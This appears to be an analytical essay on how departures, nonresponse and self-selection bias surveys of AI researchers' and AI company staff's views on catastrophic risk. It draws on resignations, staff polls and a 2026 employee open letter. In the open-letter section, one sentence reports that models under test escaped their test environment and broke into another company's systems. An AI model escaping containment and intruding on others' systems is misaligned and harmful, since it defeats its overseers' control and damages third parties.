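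Research Triangle Institute's *Consequences of Whistleblowing for the Whistleblower in Misconduct in Science Cases* (1995) studied people who had accused scientists of misconduct. The Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in federally funded health research, commissioned the study. Online Ethics Center's *Whistleblowing* gives its main results. More than 60% of the whistleblowers suffered at least one negative consequence, such as pressure to withdraw the allegation, shunning by colleagues, reduced research support or the threat of a lawsuit. About 10% reported something more serious, such as losing their job. Most said the episode had little long-term effect on their careers. Even among those whose careers suffered most, fewer than 18% said they would be unwilling to come forward again.

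About half of the whistleblowers who answered a survey by the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, said their employers had fired them, a much worse result, according to CBS News' *What Happens To Whistleblowers?*. People who have lost their jobs have more reason to contact such a group and answer its questions than people whose managers welcomed their reports. A survey of current federal staff has the opposite bias, since it misses everyone whose agency forced them out. The true rate of dismissal is probably between the rates these two kinds of survey find, and measuring it would require following everyone who reported a problem, including those who left.

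Most people who see a problem don't report it, so they never risk retaliation. In one federal survey, 70% of employees who said they knew of fraud, waste or mismanagement had not reported it, according to an abstract published by the Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs. Suppose 1,000 employees know of a problem, 300 report it and 10% of those lose their jobs or their funding. That is 30 people, compared with 700 who kept quiet and are still at work. This is only a rough guide, because it combines figures for federal employees and scientists. It suggests that dismissals distort staff opinion less than silence does, unless an organisation is small or its few open critics are far more worried than everyone else.

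### Poor work, mistaken concerns and dissenters who do well

Some people who raise concerns also do bad work, and managers may have good reason to demote them. The NRC's study gives the example of an employee whose manager cancels her training after she dissents. She may believe she is being punished when the cancellation has nothing to do with her dissent. The study lists four things an employee would need to show before investigators could reasonably suspect discrimination: that she raised a concern, that her managers knew about it, that something bad happened to her at work, and that the concern was at least part of the reason. The first three are usually easy to document, but the last depends on what the managers were thinking.

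A researcher could compare dissenters with colleagues who had similar performance ratings before the dissent. If the dissenters' ratings fell more, poor work would be a less likely explanation, though their work might have suffered while they prepared their objections. The NRC has only about 15 non-concurrences a year, so collecting enough cases would take many years.

Other dissenters are wrong. An engineer who keeps raising a fault that repeated tests have ruled out will stop getting invitations to working groups, and her colleagues may make better decisions without her. Her absence still lowers the group's average risk estimate, just as it would if she had been right.

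Many dissenters also report no harm. Government Executive reported that when the NRC faced criticism over its 2013 survey, a spokesman pointed out that the head of its risk analysis division had formally objected to a staff paper on ageing reactors and kept his job. In 2019 another employee's dissent about reactor fuel led the agency to change some procedures, and a senior official commended him for it. More than 1,000 State Department employees signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban in 2017. Its main author told POGO that she had never felt retaliated against, but she knew of one person who she believed had faced retaliation and who had quietly retired.

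POGO found that staff seldom use most of the formal dissent channels it examined. Many employees thought the channels were pointless or dangerous to use, while some former senior officials thought people were comfortable enough disagreeing with their managers in less formal ways. The number of formal dissents therefore can't be used to measure how worried an agency's staff are, since there could be very few either because staff are afraid or because they are comfortable raising disagreements informally.

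A dissenter can also keep their job after a serious attempt to punish them. Lawrence Criscione, an engineer at the NRC, believed that the agency was ignoring the danger to a reactor downstream of a large dam. In 2012 he sent a report about it to several congressional offices. At his superiors' request, the inspector general investigated him and then referred him to prosecutors for alleged computer fraud. The prosecutors declined to bring a case, and he was still working at the agency in 2020. A staff survey that year could have included his opinion, but it would have missed the opinions of any colleagues who had watched his case and decided to stay silent.

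## What surveys of current staff and active researchers leave out

A laboratory could get an honest answer from every member of its staff and still learn nothing about the people who had quit in alarm. A survey's response rate is the share of people on the list who answered. Someone who left last year is not on the list, so her absence does not lower the rate.

### Response rates and people who were never asked

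Suppose a laboratory hired 1,000 people over five years and 400 of them have left. It sends a questionnaire to the remaining 600, and 540 answer. The response rate is an excellent 90%, but the answers come from only 54% of the people hired. Even if all 600 answered, that share would rise only to 60%, because the 400 who left never got a questionnaire.

Pew Research Center's *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use* gives two response rates for an October 2024 survey. Pew keeps a standing panel of randomly selected American adults, and 90% of the workers it sampled from the panel responded. The rate was 3% when Pew also counted people who hadn't responded to panel recruitment or had since dropped out. The lower rate shows how many people are missing, but it doesn't prove that the results are wrong, since those people may think much like the ones who responded. An employer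 could calculate a similar rate from its payroll records by counting everyone it had hired since a given year.

Research on customers can have the same gap. In 2026 Anthropic published a study of 58 organisations that use its AI model, Claude. TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs* pointed out that the study left out organisations that had tried Claude and given it up. Those organisations would probably have had the most to say about Claude's faults.

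### What checks for nonresponse can find

Researchers can at least look up the people they invited who didn't answer. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues invited 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 21% responded. The researchers used websites and public profiles to compare 406 respondents with a random sample of 399 nonrespondents. (The paper elsewhere counts 352 respondents, perhaps because some people started the survey without finishing it.) The two groups were similar in citation count, seniority, gender and country of origin.

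This is reassuring only if those characteristics are related to opinion. Citation count and seniority did not predict when respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task, so a match on them is weak evidence that nonrespondents had similar views. Region is more useful to compare, because respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected this to happen in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those from North America. A large imbalance between regions would therefore have distorted the result. But a nonrespondent's risk estimate can't be inferred from a list of publications, and the researchers acknowledged that they could not rule out differences they hadn't measured.

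A more direct check is to persuade some of the nonrespondents to answer. In an earlier survey of AI experts, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom pressed 28 nonrespondents to reply, and three did. So few answers could easily miss a large difference. Even if 30% of the nonrespondents had been seriously alarmed, the chance that none of those three was alarmed would have been about one in three.

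The next large check found bigger differences between respondents and nonrespondents. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe a 2023 survey with a 15% response rate. They compared 369 respondents with 589 nonrespondents and found that people working in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the average, and people with at least 1,000 citations 69% as likely. Most of the characteristics they checked had little connection with people's forecasts, so Grace and colleagues did not think these differences had affected the results much.

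The survey's organizers also tried to prevent nonresponse bias. They offered $50 for taking part, sent at least four reminders, and told people only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, so that those worried about extinction would not be more likely than others to respond. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so campaigners probably did not dominate the sample.

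All these checks cover only the people on the list. Even if all 1,634 researchers had answered in 2016, the survey would have included no one who gave up research in 2013.

Some leavers may also disappear from the list before anyone calculates the response rate. For the 2023 survey, the researchers collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Messages to 1,607 of those addresses bounced or failed, so the researchers calculated the 15% response rate from the remaining 18,459. Measured against all the names, the rate was just under 13%. The difference is small, and excluding failed addresses is reasonable for measuring how many people ignored an invitation. But work addresses often stop working when people change jobs, so the failed addresses may have belonged disproportionately to people who had left.

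### Who counts as an active AI researcher

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group that draws its sampling frames from recent publications. Its 2023 survey went to people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading conferences and journals. A researcher who published in 2022 and quit in the summer of 2023 would still have been invited that October, but one who quit in 2020 would not. Someone who had moved to a company that kept its research secret would not have been invited either, even if she was still building AI systems. The frame therefore leaves out many people who have left the field and some who are central to it.

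In that survey, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. Respondents in academia and industry had the same median, 5%, which counts against the idea that simply working for a company makes researchers less worried.

Comparing the median answers of researchers in academia and industry provides only weak evidence about selective exit. "Industry" covers all kinds of companies, most of which don't build the most powerful models. Anyone who had left both academia and industry would be in neither group, and a median can stay the same even if the most worried people leave.

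People who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the question had a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. If thinking about the danger makes people worry and worry makes them leave, a field could gradually lose the people who have considered the question most carefully. But Grace and colleagues point out that worry may instead lead people to think about the danger. Another comparison in their paper is harder to use because two of the reported figures contradict each other. The paper reports that 71% of people who had thought a lot put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, but it also gives that group's median for the same outcome as 5%.

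AI Impacts published a newer survey in September 2026, using answers it had collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at the same six venues, and 10% responded. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. The median estimate for extinction or similar disempowerment was 10%, double the 2023 figure, and the mean was 18.3%.

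The doubling probably exaggerates how much opinion changed. The mean rose by only about two points. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, compared with 41% to 51% in 2023, depending on the wording. If many people choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, a modest change in opinion can move the median from one to the other. The two surveys also used different lists of authors, so some of the change may have come from who was publishing rather than from anyone becoming more worried.

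The researchers think their newer survey probably underrepresents people at the companies building the most advanced AI, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it draws on. A company's entire staff could disappear from such a survey if it stopped publishing there, even if nobody resigned. The missing people might be more or less worried than academics, so their absence could bias the average in either direction. The results are also old for a field that changes this quickly. Respondents answered in December 2024, almost two years before the resignations and warnings of September 2026.

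A survey that samples more widely can include people who have left companies and universities. In late 2025, MIT surveyed 272 experts from academia, industry, government and civil society. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that they judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A worried engineer who had moved from a company to a campaign group could have been on this panel. But the study's figures can't be compared with the AI Impacts median, because the study also counted losses of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe. People who worry about AI may also have been more willing to answer three rounds of questions about its dangers.

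The news site Cybernews drew on a different group in October 2026, when it surveyed 103 researchers who had contributed to AI papers, including preprints (papers posted online before peer review). According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, almost 40% wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down. Including preprints may bring in people who don't publish at the main conferences. But with so few respondents, the figure could be off by nine or ten percentage points by chance alone, even if Cybernews had chosen them at random.

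### Anthropic's poll of its own staff

A company can survey its own staff, including people whom surveys of published authors miss. Anthropic polled 1,334 of its employees between 9 and 12 August 2026, while Morning Consult asked 10,980 American adults similar questions. Anthropic's research arm published the comparison as *The AI Expectations Gap*. NDTV, TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* and IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* report the main answers.

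| | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Think current AI can already design, run and publish a scientific study | About 25% | About 25% |
| Expect AI to carry out a study by itself by 2027 | About 90% | 38% |
| Expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Average share of their own work they expect AI to be able to do by 2030 | 75% | 28% (workers) |
| Median economic growth in 2030 implied by their answers | 17.1% | 5.4% |

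Most of the staff also expected US unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030, and 95% expected Anthropic to employ more people within a year.

These answers concern what AI will be able to do, how much work it will take over and how that will affect the economy, and none of them is a risk estimate. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which uses the public survey, lists questions on capabilities, adoption, autonomy, productivity and how long people take to find new jobs. It also states that its economic model leaves out possible catastrophic risks.

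The poll therefore can't show whether Anthropic's staff are worried about catastrophe. Someone who expects a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 may be pleased or frightened by the prospect. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, was worried partly by fast progress, so he and an unworried colleague could have given the same answers to most of these questions.

The poll's results apply to the employees who answered it, and perhaps to the rest of the staff at the time. Shibu (2025), in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, reported that the company had 3,000 employees in December 2025. If the company sent the poll to everyone, the response rate was about 44% assuming no growth since then, or about 22% if the staff had doubled. The poll missed anyone who had left by 9 August. Coxon was still on the staff and could have taken part, but a poll on the same subject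 in October would have missed him.

The staff's answers are very different from the public's, but departures are only one possible reason. The two groups roughly agree about what AI can do today and disagree about how fast it will improve. TecnoAndroid argues that if the staff's privileged access to AI models explained the gap, the two groups would also disagree about what AI can do today. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because someone who has seen a series of unreleased models may have learned more about the pace of improvement than about what the latest model can do.

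Occupation explains only part of the gap. Americans in computing, engineering and science expected AI to be able to do 33% of their work by 2030. Those who used it regularly expected 40%, far below the 75% that Anthropic's staff expected. Hiring could explain some of the rest, since people who expect AI to change the world have a reason to apply to Anthropic. Departures and what staff learn at work could also contribute.

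How staff receive a questionnaire can also affect who answers. For an earlier study of how its engineers and researchers used Claude, Anthropic collected 132 responses through internal channels and by approaching employees directly. This is a sensible way to hear from a range of teams, but people who had withdrawn from company discussions, or whom the organisers did not know, may have been less likely to take part.

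### Staff who keep their views to themselves

A worried employee who receives a survey may ignore it or understate her concern. Suppose a laboratory has 100 staff. Eighty put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and twenty put it at 40%, so the true mean is 12%. If ten of the worried staff ignore the survey, the mean response is 8.9%, with a response rate of 90%. If those ten answer "5%" instead, the mean is 8.5%, with a response rate of 100%. The second result is less accurate despite the higher response rate, and comparing respondents with nonrespondents could not reveal the error because everyone responded.

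People may also stop speaking up before they leave. Burris, Detert and Chiaburu, in *Quitting Before Leaving* (2008), found that employees who had begun to detach from their organisation were less likely to suggest improvements to their bosses. This is a problem for Hirschman's theory if it treats exit and voice as alternatives, since someone might give up on voice months before choosing exit. During those months, her colleagues would no longer hear her objections even though she was still an employee.

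The study covered ordinary workplace suggestions, not warnings of disaster, and did not test whether detached employees give misleading answers to questionnaires. An engineer who has already accepted another job may speak more freely because her boss can no longer do much to her. But if the same pattern holds in hazardous work, an organisation could stop hearing from its most worried staff well before they leave. Managers who judge opinion by what people say in meetings would then hear fewer concerns before they saw the resignations, and might mistake this for growing confidence.

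Anonymity can recover some of the missing opinions because it removes one reason for hiding them. Coxon claims that executives soften their language in the press but express fear in private, according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. If he is right, an anonymous survey of these executives would show more alarm than their public statements do. Experts in the MIT study rated each risk anonymously, partly to reduce the pressure to agree with one another.

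Anonymity works only if staff believe in it. A survey that doesn't collect names may still collect each person's team, seniority and year of joining, which together could identify someone in a team of six. Staff who fear retaliation may trust a university or an independent polling firm more than their own employer. Even a perfectly secure survey misses the views of people who no longer care enough to open it.

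An organisation could estimate how much fear of identification changes its staff's answers by giving a randomly chosen half an anonymous form and the other half a form with their names on it. If the anonymous group's mean risk estimate was 12% and the named group's was 8%, that fear would probably account for about four points. The true effect could be larger, since some people in the anonymous group might doubt that the form is anonymous. Named staff could instead give higher estimates in a team where everyone is expected to be alarmed and a calm member is embarrassed to say so.

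### An audience that chose to hear about extinction

Selection can also make a group look far more worried than the population it comes from. In March 2026, Harvard University hosted a talk by Nate Soares about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the danger of superhuman AI. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before the talk and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, about three times the 2023 mean of 16.2% among AI researchers.

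The audience had chosen to attend an evening event with an alarming title, so they were hardly typical even of Harvard. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in a 2024 survey. The talk took place two years after that survey and few of the audience were undergraduates, but a gap that large is probably due in large part to who chose to attend.

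The comparison with AI researchers can't be used to measure the effect of self-selection. The Harvard respondents were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised their estimates. They also chose from seven ranges instead of writing any number, and AI had advanced a great deal since the 2023 survey. Kestin and Soares note these differences and add that the researchers' answers may be biased too. People who choose a career in AI might give lower estimates, while their technical knowledge could raise them.

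Some of the audience also dropped out during the evening. About 180 people attended and 129 answered the first survey, but the mean of 50.5% comes from the 89 who also answered the second. The other 40 may have left early, lost interest or forgotten the second form. If they had averaged 30% before the talk, the mean for all 129 would have been about 44%. Staff surveys also miss people who left, but here the likely bias is towards alarm, because people who found the argument silly had less reason to stay to the end.

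After the talk, the mean among the 89 rose to 56.9%. The same people answered both surveys, so departures can't explain the rise. Some may have felt pressure to give a higher number after an hour of discussion about extinction, although the poll was anonymous.

### What a staff survey can claim

Suppose a laboratory surveys its staff about the chance of catastrophe, 90% of them answer, and their mean estimate is 5%. The laboratory could accurately report that average for the staff who worked there in August and answered the survey, but it could not conclude that the average is the same for everyone who has worked on the technology.

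## AI companies from 2024 to 2026: alarm among leavers and stayers

Since 2024, some researchers have quit leading AI companies and warned that the companies are being careless with a dangerous technology. Their departures fit the claim that worried insiders leave. But many colleagues who stayed describe the danger in much the same terms, sometimes with their employer's approval, which we would not expect from that claim.

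### Safety staff who left OpenAI in 2024

The usual estimate of how many safety staff OpenAI lost comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked in its governance division from 2022 to 2024. He told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most mental work as well as people can, and that nearly half had left, leaving about 16. Kokotajlo thought they had given up individually, not as part of a coordinated protest. The figure is one person's unofficial count, and he was hardly neutral, having resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly.

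Some of the leavers explained why they quit. One had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was set up to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people. He said he quit because the company was putting "newer, shinier products" ahead of safety (Landymore, *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*). Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher, found before she left in 2024 that the organisation was becoming more siloed and that it was getting harder to shape the technology's direction (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Hirschman's theory predicts that people like her will leave, because loyalty depends on some hope of changing things.

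These departures would have changed the results of a survey of the safety staff much more than those of a company-wide survey. Suppose the 14 people who left put the chance of catastrophe at 50% and the 16 who stayed put it at 30%. A survey of the remaining safety staff would give an average of 30%, down from 39% among all 30. If the company employed 1,500 people before the departures and those outside the safety group averaged 10%, the company-wide average would fall by less than half a percentage point.

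Holod's *СМИ* (2025) reported that Axios had counted at least 10 people, including several senior managers, who had left leading AI companies by June 2025 over serious fears about the technology. The count is a minimum because reporters can include only the people whose reasons they discover.

### Resignations in 2026

In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned with a letter warning that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and a series of connected crises. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that he hoped to study poetry. We can't tell from the letter how likely he thought an AI catastrophe was. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost*, at least three other technical staff had recently left Anthropic, and all seemed to be staying in or around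 the AI industry.

Jacob Coxon's resignation statement in September was much more specific. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduced the statement in full. Coxon thought both companies were racing to build self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He called this a hubristic gamble that no private company should take, and argued that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. But he was optimistic that companies could agree to slow down. He asked other researchers to consider calling for different conditions, which is voice in Hirschman's terms, rather than telling them to quit.

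David Robinson left OpenAI after more than three years and explained why in an October essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had helped draft the company's preparedness framework, its policy for handling severe risks, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches. According to Financial Express, he objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening their safeguards as problems appeared. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection in case one fails. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Robinson thought AI systems could, in the extreme case, threaten humanity's survival (Business Today), but his main complaint was about how the company worked.

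Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team, and quit in about August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, published that November, Zarkesh (2026) wrote that he left partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. He thought the company had sped up the AI race by advancing the technology, pressuring its rivals, and viewing them with a hostility that made cooperation harder. He also gave it a lot of credit for its safety research and for some recent sacrifices, such as delaying its next big training run.

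Coxon, Robinson and Zarkesh all accused companies of acting badly, but in these accounts none of them gives his own probability of extinction. A colleague could accept every accusation without changing their own risk estimate. Rotblat, too, left the Manhattan Project without having raised his risk estimate.

### Colleagues who agreed with Coxon and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems act as people intend) at Anthropic, responded to Coxon's resignation by agreeing with him. Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues do believe AI could kill everyone, and he put the chance of that happening within the next decade above 10%. That estimate was his own, although Financial Express later attributed it to Anthropic. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one, as Nolan reported.

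Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior AI employees are, the more concerned they tend to be. If he is right, the pattern is the opposite of the one that selective exit should produce, in which long-serving staff are the calmest. Seniority isn't the same as length of service, though, and Marks gave no figures. Senior people may have joined years ago, when few people wanted to work on AI's dangers unless they had strong views about them. If so, these early recruits could be more worried than last year's hires even after many of them had left.

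Other employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios in November 2026 that executives had become out of touch with the severity of the risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*. This may not contradict Marks, who might have had different people in mind, since a senior researcher isn't necessarily an executive. An executive might also give a high risk estimate when asked and then approve a launch that her staff think is reckless.

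Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also spoken publicly without leaving. In September 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, released video interviews with current and former staff. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI leads to extinction at 10% or more, which he called ridiculously high. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said the companies were racing one another more or less blindfolded. He may stay because he thinks his work there reduces the risk. If so, the higher he thinks the risk is, the more reason he has to stay.

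### Who signed the Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

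The software developer akrolsmir saved the list of names that day and recorded 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Coxon was among those named. By early August the total was 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog.

Andrew Trask compared the number of launch-day signatories from each company with the number of people who listed that company as their employer on LinkedIn. Zvi reproduced his figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

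| Employer | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

These percentages are rough. Trask counted signatories by searching the web page for each company's name. His staff figure for Google seems to cover only DeepMind, but the signatories included people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. Even if all 1,324 eventual signatories had worked for these three companies, they would have made up only about 5% of the staff.

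The letter asked for the ability to slow down later, which people could support for many reasons, so the 5% of staff who signed can't be taken as the share who are worried. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* described wide disagreement among the signatories. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberately pacing AI would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a deadly race towards an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. A staff survey might find a large difference between the two men's risk estimates, which a count of signatures doesn't record.

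Not signing is just as hard to interpret. An employee might not have signed because she was on holiday, thought the letter too weak or worried about her visa. Zvi also thought the organisers had concentrated on well-known people, who signed at a much higher rate than 4%. Anthropic's high share of signatories may reflect a more worried staff, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its other founders had signed too, so employees had little reason to fear that signing would hurt their careers.

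### People who join because they are worried

Worry can bring people into an AI company as well as drive them out. Zarkesh joined Anthropic largely because he believed the world would be better off if the people building powerful AI understood its risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them. He thinks the company selects for altruistic employees. If he is right, Anthropic's staff were unusually worried when they joined, and a survey of them could show more alarm than a survey of everyone competent to judge the risk.

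He also wrote that not many people leave Anthropic, so hiring has probably changed the staff's average opinion more than selective exit has. One press report put the company's staff at 3,000 in December 2025, and Trask found 5,567 on LinkedIn the following July. The two counts may not be comparable, but if they are, at least 46% of the staff had been there for less than eight months. We don't know whether these recruits were as worried as the people who joined when Anthropic was small. Now that the company is rich and famous, it attracts people who would not have applied to a small laboratory with a mission.

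Joining out of worry can lead to a different kind of selection. A person who joins to make AI safer has to believe she can do this better inside the company than outside it. If she stops believing that, she loses her reason to stay, even if her risk estimate hasn't changed. Zarkesh lost that belief, while Hubinger and Cerón Uribe, who have publicly expressed at least as much worry about AI itself, have stayed. Survivorship bias at such a company could therefore be small in staff estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, but large in staff opinion on whether the company is making one less likely, because people who think it isn't have the most reason to leave.

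Zarkesh thinks that staying also affects how people answer the second question. He had doubts while he worked at Anthropic, but he didn't realize how much motivated reasoning he had been doing until he left. Believing that rivals are irresponsible makes it easier to justify working at Anthropic, so staff have a reason to keep believing it. This is one leaver's account of his own mind, and people who have made a sacrifice by leaving have their own reasons to conclude that they were right. But it suggests that Anthropic's staff could be realistic about the dangers of AI and still be biased about the company's role in them.

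### When worried staff move to another company

Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI to start the company in 2021, as ABC7's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) recounts. One of them, Dario Amodei, had concerns about OpenAI's ethics, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024). By February 2024 he was running a company that had raised $7.3 billion, and he put the chance that AI could destroy humanity at between 10% and 25%. He had left OpenAI but stayed in the field, so a survey of OpenAI's staff that year would have missed him, though a survey of AI companies could have included him.

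Some of the best-known people to leave OpenAI in 2024 were still building AI two years later. Jan Leike, who had co-led the Superalignment team, signed Pacing the Frontier as an employee of Anthropic. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, signed as chief scientist of another AI company, Thinking Machines. Coxon also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, but later left Anthropic too. Such moves would help explain why he found the stakes better understood at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

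Suppose a company standing in for OpenAI has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 put the chance of catastrophe at 40% and the rest put it at 5%. A second company has 500 employees, and 100 of them also say 40%. Sixty of the worried employees then leave the first company. Fifty join the second, and ten leave the field.

| | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| First company | 8.5% | 6.5% |
| Second company | 12.0% | 14.5% |
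| Both together | 9.7% | 9.5% |

The first company has lost most of its worried staff, so a survey there would show that opinion had become noticeably calmer. But the average across both companies has hardly changed, because it still includes most of the worried people. An analyst who studied only the first company would greatly overestimate the effect of departures on the field, though the industry average alone would not show how much calmer discussions at that company may have become.

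The answer also depends on how the field is defined. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and is now chief scientist of Resolution, a non-profit. Campbell went on to Eleos AI Research, which studies the moral status of AI systems, and Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project. All three have left the field if it means the companies, but not if it includes everyone who works on AI risk for a living. Anyone who counts the worried people who have "left AI" has to choose a definition, and that choice could change the result more than the departures themselves.

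### Speaking out without leaving

A worried employee who can object in public has less reason to resign in order to be heard. She may also feel more comfortable in her job if she has said publicly what she thinks of it. By 2026 the companies allowed a good deal of public objection. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both responded to Pacing the Frontier with supportive statements. Hubinger and Marks backed a resigning colleague under their own names.

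Staff also seem to have become less afraid to put their names to open letters. When current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in 2024, four of the five signatories then working at an AI company withheld their names. In the July 2026 letter, 24% of signatories did. But the two letters asked for different things. The first accused the companies of holding back information and demanded protection for people who criticise them, while the second asked the government for help with a problem the companies acknowledged. The 2026 figure therefore shows that staff feel safe taking a position their chief executive shares. They may be much less comfortable opposing a launch.

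Companies have a practical reason to put up with criticism. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that they fear their staff will decide they work for the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. Hirschman likewise connected voice with the threat of exit. But staff who spoke to Palisade Research said the companies celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution.

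Being able to criticize a company openly doesn't keep every worried employee there. Coxon signed Pacing the Frontier in July and resigned six weeks later. A company can also tolerate criticism without acting on it, as President Johnson's officials did when they made George Ball their official doubter. If that is happening at AI companies, open criticism would keep worried people on the staff, and in any survey of it, but give them little influence over what the company does. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* reported that by November 2026 some insiders were telling Axios that all new training should stop. Axios had more than two dozen sources and did not name the employees who feared that their leaders would put profit first, so staff still seem to prefer speaking anonymously on that subject.

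### Why comparing named people doesn't measure the bias

The gap between leavers' and stayers' public estimates is almost meaningless as a measure of how much more worried leavers are. Irving wrote in October 2026 that there was about a 50% chance of everyone dying because of smarter-than-human AI. Hubinger and Nanda, who stayed, gave figures of more than 10% and at least 10%. Subtracting either figure from Irving's gives a gap of about 40 points.

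The three were answering different questions. Hubinger was talking about the next decade. Irving thought that what people do in the next two to ten years would settle the outcome, but the deaths could come later. "More than 10%" is also a minimum, so a person who says it might believe 15% or 60%.

A bigger problem is that all three chose to speak. Someone who leaves an AI company for a better salary has no reason to publish an essay or video about extinction, and neither does a contented engineer who stays. Some leavers have also signed agreements that limit what they can say. Suppose a company hired 1,000 people and 100 have left. Five of the leavers put the risk at 50%, and the other 95, who left for ordinary reasons, put it at 5%. Of the 900 stayers, 90 put it at 40% and 810 at 5%. The average estimate is 7.25% among leavers and 8.5% among stayers, so a survey of the stayers would slightly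 overstate the cohort's alarm. But if only the most worried people in each group speak publicly, newspapers will quote leavers at 50% and stayers at 40%, and readers will conclude that the worried people are leaving.

It is also hard to decide who counts as a worried leaver. Sharma mentioned AI as one of many dangers. Landymore reports that Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left OpenAI quietly after accusing it in an internal message of turning his team into a propaganda arm. That is a serious complaint about honesty, but it is unrelated to extinction.

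People's opinions can also change after they leave. Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with people outside Anthropic over three months, and was surprised by how much his perspective shifted. If a researcher had interviewed him in November and compared his answers with those of his former colleagues, part of the difference would have come from those three months. To measure selective exit, the researcher would need to know what he thought on his last day at work.

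Stayers change their minds too. Andrew Curran, who writes about AI, thought that attitudes among the people he knew at AI companies had begun to shift in June 2026, as they saw what newer models could do in internal tests. If his impression is right, the opinions of people who left OpenAI in 2024 can't sensibly be compared with those of people who work there now. A stayer in 2026 might be more worried than a leaver was in 2024 because she has seen two more years of progress.

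Money also affects when people leave. Anthropic went public in November 2026, which gave staff who owned shares a good reason to stay until then. Coxon had already left and, as Zvi noted in *AI #195*, pledged to donate his equity. If many people leave Anthropic in 2027, some will be leaving because they are alarmed and others because they are rich, and the number of departures won't show how many left for each reason.

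### Whether insiders know more about extinction risk

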